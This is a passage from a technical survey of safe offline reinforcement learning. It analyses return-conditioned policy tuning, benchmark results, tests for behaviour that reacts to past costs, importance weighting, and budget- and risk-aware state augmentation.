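The upper bound $u(z)$ for a target $z$ is the predicted cost plus $\alpha$ standard deviations, or an earlier upper bound if that was lower. At test number $j$,

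$$\alpha_j = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{|\mathcal Z|\,j^2\pi^2}{6\Delta}},$$

where $|\mathcal Z|$ is the number of candidate targets, $\Delta$ is the accepted probability of failure, and $\pi$ is the number 3.14, not a policy. With 100 candidates and a 5% failure probability, $\alpha$ is 4.0 at the first test and 5.0 at the tenth. The margin is wide because the bounds have to hold for all candidates and all tests at once.

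A safe target $z$ allows the algorithm to add another target $z'$ if

$$u(z) + L\,d(z,z') \le b.$$

Here $b$ is the cost limit, $d$ is the distance between the targets, and $L$ is a smoothness constant that limits how fast the actual cost can change as the target moves. Suppose the limit is 20, the upper bound on a tested target's cost is 14, and $L$ is 2. The algorithm may add targets within a distance of 3 from the tested one, since 14 + 2 × 3 = 20.

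### Results on nine tasks

The table compares the constrained decision transformer with and without this tuning, at a cost limit of 20. Costs and returns are averages over five runs. Returns are scaled so that 0 corresponds to the worst recorded episode and 1 to the best.

| Task | Cost, untuned | Cost, tuned | Return, untuned | Return, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 18.0 | 15.4 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
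| Ant-Circle | 44.6 | 15.4 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Car-Circle | 19.6 | 17.6 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Drone-Run | 6.8 | 10.0 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Drone-Circle | 22.4 | 18.0 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Ant-Velocity | 7.2 | 16.4 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Walker2d-Velocity | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| HalfCheetah-Velocity | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 2.4 | 8.4 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

PLS met the limit in every task. Each of the six baselines exceeded it at least once:

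| Baseline | Approach | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CPQ | Value learning that treats actions outside the data as unsafe | 1 of 9 |
| Constrained decision transformer | Return conditioning without tuning | 2 of 9 |
| COptiDICE | Reweighting of the recorded states and actions | 5 of 9 |
| CCAC | Value learning for a range of cost limits | 5 of 9 |
| BEAR-Lag | Value learning with an adjustable penalty on costs | 6 of 9 |
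| BCQ-Lag | Value learning with an adjustable penalty on costs | 8 of 9 |

CPQ was mostly safe because it achieved little. In five of the nine tasks, its return was about as low as the worst recorded episode's, or lower. Among the methods that met the limit, PLS had the highest return in seven tasks, and the untuned transformer was slightly ahead in the other two. When the limit was 40, PLS again met it in every task, and every baseline again exceeded it in at least one.

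The baselines got no online tuning, so the comparison doesn't show that PLS learns better from a log. PLS and the untuned transformer share the same network and training settings, so the difference between their results shows the value of choosing the target by experiment, with 20 episodes per test. A fairer comparison would give the other methods the same number of test episodes, for example to choose among policies trained with different cost limits.

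In the ant's velocity task, the tuned policy's average cost of 16.4 has a standard deviation of 3.8 across runs, so an individual run could easily have exceeded 20. Wachi and colleagues also report that a few targets tested during the search were unsafe, and that the algorithm soon returned to safe ones.

All nine tasks are in the group that Liu and colleagues call largely deterministic. If the observations determine the costs in these tasks, the assumption of reward-independent behaviour holds automatically, and the experiments can't show how much it matters. Goal, Button, Push and driving tasks would be a harder test of the theory.

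### What the safety theorem rests on

According to the safety theorem, every target that PLS tries has an expected cost within the limit, with probability at least $1-\Delta$. The proof is short. If $z$ is already in the safe set and the algorithm adds $z'$, then

$$J_g(\pi_{z'}) \le J_g(\pi_z) + L\,d(z,z') \le u(z) + L\,d(z,z') \le b.$$

The first inequality follows from the smoothness constant, the second from the Gaussian process model, and the third from the rule for adding targets. The argument must start from a safe target. It does not use how the log was collected.

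Wachi and colleagues set the starting ranges by hand and argue that low targets are easily safe. But lowering only the ant's target cost in the Circle task raised its actual cost, which is a reason for caution. They also chose the parameters of the Gaussian processes by hand and used the same ones for the cost in all nine tasks. If the actual cost changes more abruptly than these parameters imply, the upper bound may be too low.

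The smoothness constant is a bigger problem, because the experiments use $L = 0$. This would mean that every target has the same actual cost, which the results contradict. The rule for adding targets would also no longer depend on distance, so one safe target would be enough to admit all the others. The experiments presumably used the Gaussian process's upper bound to check each new target instead. This is sensible, but it relies entirely on the model and is not the rule in the proof.

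The assumption that behaviour is independent of rewards supports only the use of Gaussian processes, by bounding the error from return conditioning. This support is incomplete, because the bound limits the size of the error but does not show that the error changes smoothly with the target.

The tuning can therefore work when the operator reacts to costs. In the earlier counterexample, the operator drives fast after a low first cost and slowly after a high one. If the policy falls back on the operator's behaviour wherever the data have a gap, a target cost $z$ between 0.51 and 0.99 leads to an average cost of

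$$0.5z + 0.6225.$$

A Gaussian process could learn this straight line from a few tests, and with a limit of 0.95 it would identify targets from 0.51 to 0.655 as safe.

The relationship no longer holds near a target of 1, where the gap in the data moves from low first costs to high ones. The average cost is about 1.12 at a target of 0.99 but 0.88 at 1.01. Suppose the limit is 1.0 and the algorithm has tested only targets above 1.01. A smooth model would predict a still lower cost at a target of 0.98, but the average cost there is 1.11, which exceeds the limit. So the operator's reaction harms the tuning when it makes the actual cost jump.

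### Newer methods

In *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Koirala, Jiang and colleagues train a generative model to produce actions with low expected cost, then look for the highest reward among the actions it is likely to produce. They report that the method stays within the cost limits and earns more reward than earlier methods. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also tests on all 38 DSRL tasks.

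*DexDICE* (2026) learns by imitation from 10 high-return episodes, 10 safe episodes and the full dataset for each task. On a revised version of DSRL, it met the cost limit in 31 of the 38 tasks and was the best safe method in 19. The seven failures in simulation suggest that the problem is far from solved. A direct comparison with the 2023 results is unreliable because the data differ.

DSRL's definition of "safe" is also fairly weak. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* points out that the definition limits the average cost of an episode and doesn't require safety in every state. The 2023 results also average over three cost limits, so a method with costs of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.6 times the respective limits would pass with an average of 0.97, despite exceeding one limit by 50%.

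Online tuning can also enter a comparison unnoticed. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes earlier work that tested its policy every 20,000 training steps and reported the best result after a million steps. This requires access to the simulator, which the usual DSRL baselines do not have during training. *Beyond Hard Constraints* uses the final policy for its own comparison.

### Experiments that vary the data

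Liu and colleagues provide filters that change a dataset's coverage. In their tests, most methods had lower costs when trained on a larger share of the episodes. The constrained decision transformer was robust to sparse data, while the costs of BCQ-Lag and CPQ depended strongly on the amount of data.

They also removed the low-cost episodes that had high returns. The remaining data encouraged risk-taking, and in the Bullet tasks the learned policies usually had high returns and high costs. When they instead removed the high-cost episodes that had high returns, the policies tended to be safer. This is direct evidence that the composition of the log affects safety, at least for the methods tested.

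Two newer papers vary the data in other ways. *DexDICE* changes the amount and quality of the safe demonstrations on six tasks. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) selects episodes before training and compares its selection with random selection and selection by return on 15 DSRL tasks. These comparisons keep the number of selected episodes the same, which helps separate the effect of choosing better episodes from that of having more.

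None of these experiments varies whether the behaviour policy reacts to past costs. In the closest one, Liu and colleagues used a filter to relabel up to 10% of the high-cost episodes as lucky ones with low costs and high returns. This made several methods perform much worse, including CPQ in the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

The relabelling could also accidentally break the assumption of reward-independent behaviour. If an early step shows a lower cost than its state and action would normally produce, the episode must have been relabelled, and reckless actions are likely to follow. But Liu and colleagues do not say how they spread the changes over the steps of an episode. The false totals also do harm of their own by presenting dangerous behaviour as safe, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of dependence on past costs.

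## How can dependence on past rewards and costs be detected, corrected or used?

An engineer who doesn't know how a log was produced can check whether the behaviour in it reacts to past rewards and costs. The basic check is to train two models to predict the recorded action, one using past states and actions and the other also using past rewards and costs. If the second model predicts better on episodes kept out of training, the behaviour probably depends on past rewards or costs. Better predictions on the training episodes would prove little, because a model with more inputs can nearly always fit them better.

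The operator of the hospital cart slows down with probability 0.9 after a near miss and 0.3 otherwise. Models of behaviour are often scored by the log loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the recorded action. At step 4, the log loss is 0.69 for the best model without past costs as inputs and 0.54 for the best model with them.

### Tests and their limits

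If past states and actions take only a few values, a shuffling test has an exact error rate. Suppose 40 runs have the same states and actions up to step 4. Ten had a near miss at step 3, and the operator then slowed down in nine of those, but in only nine of the other 30. If the operator ignored costs, the ten near misses would be equally likely to fall on any ten of the 40 runs. Only about one arrangement in 760 puts nine or more of them on runs where the operator slowed down.

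With continuous states, no two runs have exactly the same past states and actions, so past costs cannot be shuffled between matching runs. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no other test avoids the problem. Let $X$ be the next action, $Y$ the past costs and $Z$ the past states and actions. Suppose a test of whether $X$ and $Y$ are independent given a continuous $Z$ has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which they are. Then it detects dependence with probability at most 5%, whatever the dependence and however large the sample, which is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

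For example, suppose the log records the cart's position to unlimited precision. In one world, costs are random and the operator reacts to them. In another, an arbitrary table determines the cost from the far decimals of the position. An operator who reacts to costs in the second world is reacting to the state, so behaviour is reward-independent. No two runs share the same far decimals, so if the table's entries are random, the second world's logs look just like the first's. A test must keep its false-alarm rate at 5% for every possible table, so it can't reject more than 5% of the time in the first world either.

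Someone who knew the table could often tell the two cases apart, but the tester doesn't know which table to rule out. Shah and Peters show that some dependent distributions differ from each individual conditionally independent distribution by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event.

Real corridors don't work like this, and practical tests assume that they don't. Shah and Peters propose fitting two regressions on the past states and actions, one that predicts the next action and one that predicts the past cost. For each run, multiply the two prediction errors and call the product $R_i$. The test statistic is

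$$T = \frac{\sqrt n\,\bar R}{\operatorname{sd}(R)}.$$

If the action and the cost are conditionally independent, $T$ is approximately standard normal, provided the product of the regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$. For the nervous operator, with exact regressions, 100 runs give a $T$ of about 5.7, far above the usual threshold of 1.96.

Poor regressions cause false alarms. If both models underestimate the effect of crowding, both of their errors contain part of that effect, and $T$ can be large even though the operator never notices a near miss.

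The test also misses some reactions. In the counterexample to the theorem of Wachi and colleagues, the operator drives fast after a first cost below 0.5 and slowly otherwise. The correlation between cost and speed is −0.75, so the test easily detects this reaction. If the operator instead drove fast whenever the fourth decimal of the first cost was even, the correlation would be almost zero and the test would miss the reaction, but the log would have the same kind of gaps. No person drives like that, but a program with several cut-offs might come close. The theorem is most vulnerable to abrupt reactions to small fluctuations, and smooth regressions are bad at detecting such reactions.

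A negative result means only that the log shows no dependence of the kind the test can detect at this sample size. A confidence interval is more informative. Suppose an operator slows down after 47 of 100 near misses (47%) and on 135 of 300 other occasions (45%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +13 percentage points, so a sizeable reaction is still possible.

Shah and Peters note that conditional independence is testable if the tester knows the distribution of one variable given the conditioning variables. For example, a simulator may give the distribution of the cost for each state, action and next state. The tester can then redraw all the costs many times and check whether the recorded costs predict the next action better than the redrawn ones. If a program chose the actions, it is simpler to read its code to see whether it used past costs.

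A positive result can have several causes. The operator may be reacting to past costs or to something nobody recorded, such as a wet floor. Or somebody may have filtered the episodes by their totals, which can create the dependence even if the operator reacts to nothing. The theorem's condition fails in all three cases, but the remedies below only address reactions to logged information.

### Recording or estimating the action probabilities

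When software collects the data, the easiest remedy is to save the probability of each action when it is chosen. Importance weights computed from these probabilities are correct no matter how the software reacted to past costs. When a human operator chooses the actions, the analyst has to estimate the probabilities from the full history, including costs.

Estimation sounds like second best, but Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that it often beats using the true probabilities. Suppose a behaviour policy picks a risky action, which always costs 1, half the time. By luck, it does so in 7 of 10 episodes. The estimated cost of always taking the risk is

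$$\frac{7 \times 1/0.5}{10} = 1.4 \quad\text{with the true probability, and}\quad \frac{7 \times 1/0.7}{10} = 1.0$$

with the observed frequency, which is exactly right. The frequency corrects for the luck in this particular log. In a small grid world, probabilities estimated from a separate dataset didn't have this advantage and gave less accurate answers than the true ones.

Hanna and colleagues also varied how many past steps the estimated probabilities depended on. In a problem with five states and five steps, only the version based on the current state alone gave smaller errors than the true probabilities when data were scarce, but every version did when data were plentiful. With the full history, the error eventually fell more than 20 orders of magnitude below the error with three past steps. On two simulated robots, with 400 episodes per estimate, probabilities from a neural network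 also led to smaller errors than the true ones, although the difference was not statistically significant on one robot.

The 2025 analysis by Zhou and colleagues explains this pattern. For whole-episode weights estimated from $k$ past steps, the mean squared error is

$$\frac{V_k}{n} + O\!\left(\frac{(k+1)\,C^{2T}R_{\max}^2}{n^{3/2}\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The variance $V_k$ never rises as $k$ grows. The second term accounts for the small-sample bias, and its bound grows with $k$. Here $T$ is the last time step, $C$ the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\varepsilon$ the smallest probability that an estimated policy may give to an action. Quadrupling the number of episodes cuts the first term to a quarter and the second to an eighth. Long episodes are the main danger because, when $C = 2$, adding ten steps multiplies the second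 term by about a million.

The two-leg driver, who mostly takes the risk after a first cost of 0 and avoids it after a first cost of 1, shows both effects. The true cost of always taking the risk is 1.5. If the analyst estimates the driver's probabilities by counting how often the driver took the risk after each first cost, the standard error with 1,000 episodes is about 0.016, compared with 0.14 using the true probabilities. With 20 episodes, however, the estimate averages only 1.16. About 36% of these smaller logs contain no episode in which the driver took the risk after a first cost of 1, so the calculation omits the highest-cost outcome. The typical error is still smaller than with the true probabilities, about 0.6 against 0.96, but large errors nearly always underestimate the cost of the risky policy.

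How a longer history affects the variance depends on the estimator. In every case below, the bias can increase.

| Estimator | Large-sample variance as the history gets longer |
|---|---|
| Weighting whole episodes | Falls or stays the same |
| Weighting each step | Falls or stays the same |
| Weights combined with inaccurate value estimates | Falls or stays the same |
| Weights combined with correct value estimates | Stays the same |
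| Weights based on how often each policy visits a state and action | Rises or stays the same |

The last estimator avoids multiplying weights over many steps, but adding the history brings that multiplication back. Zhou and colleagues found the same general pattern for three of these estimators in simulations of a cart balancing a pole. They suggest choosing the history length by weighing the estimated variance against a penalty for longer histories. Their printed formula subtracts the penalty, which would reward long histories, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

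In both papers the behaviour policy is Markov, and the "history" contains past states and actions but not rewards. A longer history is therefore an optional way to reduce variance. If the operator reacts to past costs, the history must include them, or the analyst's estimate may be wrong no matter how much data there is.

In principle, weights could also correct a log before someone trains a return-conditioned policy on it. Each action's weight is its probability given past states and actions, divided by its probability given the full history. For the two-leg driver, these weights are 0.5/0.9 for the usual choice and 0.5/0.1 for the unusual one. The weighted log looks like that of a driver who takes the risk half the time regardless of the first cost, but its effective sample size is only about 36% of the original number of episodes. The correction fails completely in the counterexample,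 because the operator never drives slowly after a low first cost, so the log has no such episodes to reweight.

### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

If an operator reacts only to the total cost so far, adding that total to the state makes the behaviour Markov. But the taxi drivers that Thakral and Tô studied responded much more to money earned in the eighth hour than to money earned early in the shift, so their state would have to record when the money came in, not just the total.

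A larger state leaves less data for each value of the state. Suppose 1,000 runs begin with three fast steps in the corridor, and each step has a cost of 0.8 if there is a near miss (one time in four) and 0.1 otherwise. The operator gets more careful as the total cost rises.

| Total cost after three steps | Runs | Chance of driving fast at step 4 | Recorded fast steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 422 | 80% | 338 |
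| 1.0 | 422 | 50% | 211 |
| 1.7 | 141 | 30% | 42 |
| 2.4 | 16 | 10% | 2 |

When the state leaves out the total, a learner can estimate the cost of driving fast at step 4 from almost 600 examples. Adding the total to the state leaves about two examples for the estimate at a total of 2.4, where a mistake matters most.

Value learning can avoid much of this loss if the original state is complete. The cost of a fast step then doesn't depend on the total before it, and the total changes by a known rule, so the learner can copy each recorded step and give the copies different starting totals. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) object in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* that this increases both the size of the dataset and the dimension of the state, so training takes more computation. Copying is also wrong if a hidden cause such as traffic lasts for the whole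 run, because a high total is then evidence of bad traffic.

Adding the total cost so far to the state also means losing near-determinism. The bound of Wachi and colleagues allows for small noise in every cost, but only for rare surprises in the next state. When the state includes the total, continuous noise in the cost also affects the next state, so the probability of a surprise is 1. For five steps, the error bound is then at least 50, although no total can exceed 5.

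Rounding the total doesn't solve the problem. In the counterexample, the operator needs to know only whether the first cost was below 0.5. Adding that fact to the state makes the behaviour Markov, but it also makes the next state random, with even odds. The bound rises from 0.04 to about 8, even though the total cost is at most 2. The actual error of a return-conditioned policy that takes the whole history as input doesn't change, because that input already included the first cost.

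### Budgets and risk measures

Reactions to past costs are a nuisance in the data, but a policy that must keep every run within a fixed budget needs them. Suppose the two-leg driver has a budget of 1 per episode. The driver can take a risk after a first cost of 0, but not after a first cost of 1. The recorded state is the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the state must always be cautious to guarantee staying within the budget. If taking a risk earns a reward of 1, that policy earns nothing, whereas one that also uses the first cost earns 0.5 on average and never exceeds the budget.

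Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turn this idea into a general method. They add the remaining budget to the state. Without discounting, it starts at $b$ and falls by each cost received:

$$z_1 = b, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - g_t.$$

Costs are never negative, so a run that has exceeded its budget can't get back under it. The method replaces the reward with a large penalty whenever the remaining budget $z_t$ is below zero, which turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one. Sootla and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the new problem needs only the state and the remaining budget. As the penalty grows, the optimal values approach those of a problem with an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget. A policy trained with varying starting budgets can also work for many limits, since the limit is the initial value of $z$.

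Sootla and colleagues train by trial and error, so the guarantee describes the ideal final policy and not the runs made during training. Lin and colleagues start from a fixed log instead. One of their examples is an advertising system in which each advertiser sets a different budget, and there is no time to retrain for each. They look for the best distribution over whole episodes that stays within the budget and close to the recorded behaviour. Its solution is

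$$q_b(\text{episode}) \propto \begin{cases} p_\beta(\text{episode})\,e^{\alpha R} & \text{if the total cost is at most } b, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $p_\beta$ describes the log, $R$ is the return of the episode, and $\alpha$ depends on the budget and on how far the plan may depart from the log. A diffusion model generates whole episodes from roughly this distribution, and the policy takes the first action.

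The theorem behind the formula requires at least a fraction $e^{-\epsilon}$ of the behaviour policy's episodes to stay within the budget, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted divergence from the log. If only 5% do, $\epsilon$ must be at least 3.0.

In theory every planned episode is within the budget, but the plan may depend on lucky outcomes. With a budget of 0 for the two-leg driver, the formula keeps only episodes in which the first leg cost 0 and the driver was then cautious. In reality the first leg costs 1 in half of all runs, whatever the driver does, so half the runs exceed the budget. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that planning over whole episodes is strictly equivalent to choosing a policy only if the plan matches the environment's probabilities. This holds in deterministic environments, but not in general.

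Risk measures require the same memory. The Average-Value-at-Risk at level $\tau$, also known as conditional value at risk, is the average cost in the worst $1-\tau$ share of episodes, so $\tau = 0.9$ covers the worst tenth. In the two-leg driver's worst tenth, half the episodes have a total cost of 2 and half have a total of 1, so the average is 1.5. The clone that sees only the state has the same overall average as the driver, but a quarter of its episodes have a total of 2, so its worst tenth averages 2.

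Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, reduce the problem of minimising this measure to an ordinary decision process with a larger state. The key is a standard formula for the total cost $G$:

$$\mathrm{AVaR}_\tau(G) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(G-\nu,0)]}{1-\tau}\right\}.$$

For a fixed threshold $\nu$, the policy must minimise the expected excess above it. After a cost $c$, the threshold for the rest of the episode is $\nu - c$. *Controlled Markov Chains with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (2015) sets this out in a recursion over the remaining steps. The policy therefore needs both the current state and the remaining threshold as inputs.

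### Learning from rewards in an unknown environment

Past rewards are also evidence about an environment that is only partly known. Suppose the cart has to make five trips in a new building. The corridor earns 0.6 per trip. The lobby earns 1 per trip in half of all buildings and 0 in the others. Always taking the corridor earns 3.0, and always taking the lobby earns 2.5 on average. Another policy tries the lobby once and switches to the corridor if that trip earns 0. It earns 5.0 in buildings where the lobby earns 1 and 2.4 in the others, or 3.7 on average.

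Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline training should produce policies that adapt to past rewards when those policies will keep learning after deployment. A log with gaps is compatible with several environments. A pessimistic learner avoids whatever the log doesn't cover, whereas Ni and colleagues want the policy to keep some probability on untried actions and use a record of what happened to correct its mistakes. They suggest a Bayesian approach, which gives each plausible environment a probability and updates it as rewards arrive.

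They add that adaptive policies can still be averse to risk. However, feedback on a dangerous action comes only after the action, so safety problems need another way to limit the first attempts. Wachi and colleagues, for example, test only targets with a low predicted cost.

Algorithm distillation, which Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2022, is an earlier way to obtain adaptive policies from logs. They recorded reinforcement learning algorithms as these learned many tasks, and trained a neural network to predict each next action from a history spanning several episodes. The trained network could improve at new tasks without changing its parameters. The data would be useless if behaviour did not depend on past rewards, because the network has to learn how the recorded algorithms respond to them.

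### When each environment has its own behaviour policy

Logs from several environments can mislead an adaptive policy if each environment's operator already knew what to do there. Suppose the pharmacy is in the east wing of one building and the west wing of another, and a trip earns 1 if it reaches the pharmacy. The operators know their own buildings, so every recorded trip is successful:

| Building | Recorded trips | Reward |
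|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy in the east | East | 1 |
| Pharmacy in the west | West | 1 |

The same records could come from a single building with a pharmacy in each wing. Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020) call this MDP (Markov decision process) ambiguity in *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*. A policy can't learn from such a log to go west after an unsuccessful trip east. A test for reactions to past rewards would not detect this ambiguity, because all the recorded rewards are equal.

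Dorfman and colleagues show that the ambiguity disappears if, for every pair of environments, the data from both include some state and action for which the two differ. Someone who can still collect data can achieve this by running each operator's policy in every building. If the environments differ only in their rewards, and the reward functions are known, the existing log is enough. Reward relabelling copies the trips from one building and gives them the rewards they would have earned in the other. The log then contains trips to the east that earn 0 in the second building, as if the first operator had driven in that building.

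In experiments by Dorfman and colleagues, relabelling made a large difference when rewards were rare and each recorded agent had visited only its own goal. One task was to find a goal somewhere on a semicircle. Without relabelling, the policy treated the first point it reached on the semicircle as the goal. With relabelling, it searched along the semicircle in the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second. Relabelling had little effect where the environments' data already overlapped.

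Relabelling can't show what happens in places that the recorded episodes never reached. In a version of the semicircle task with a simulated four-legged robot, the average return was 172 when the recorded episodes started from all over the area, and 99 when they all started from the same point. Adding a pessimistic value-learning method raised the average in the single-start case only to 112.

The copies also suit some learners better than others. In a copy, a trip to the east now earns 0, but the operator's later actions are still the ones recorded after it earned 1. This mismatch does no harm in Dorfman and colleagues' method, because value learning needs only the consequences of each action. A network that imitates whole histories, as in algorithm distillation, would learn from the same copies to keep going east after every failure.
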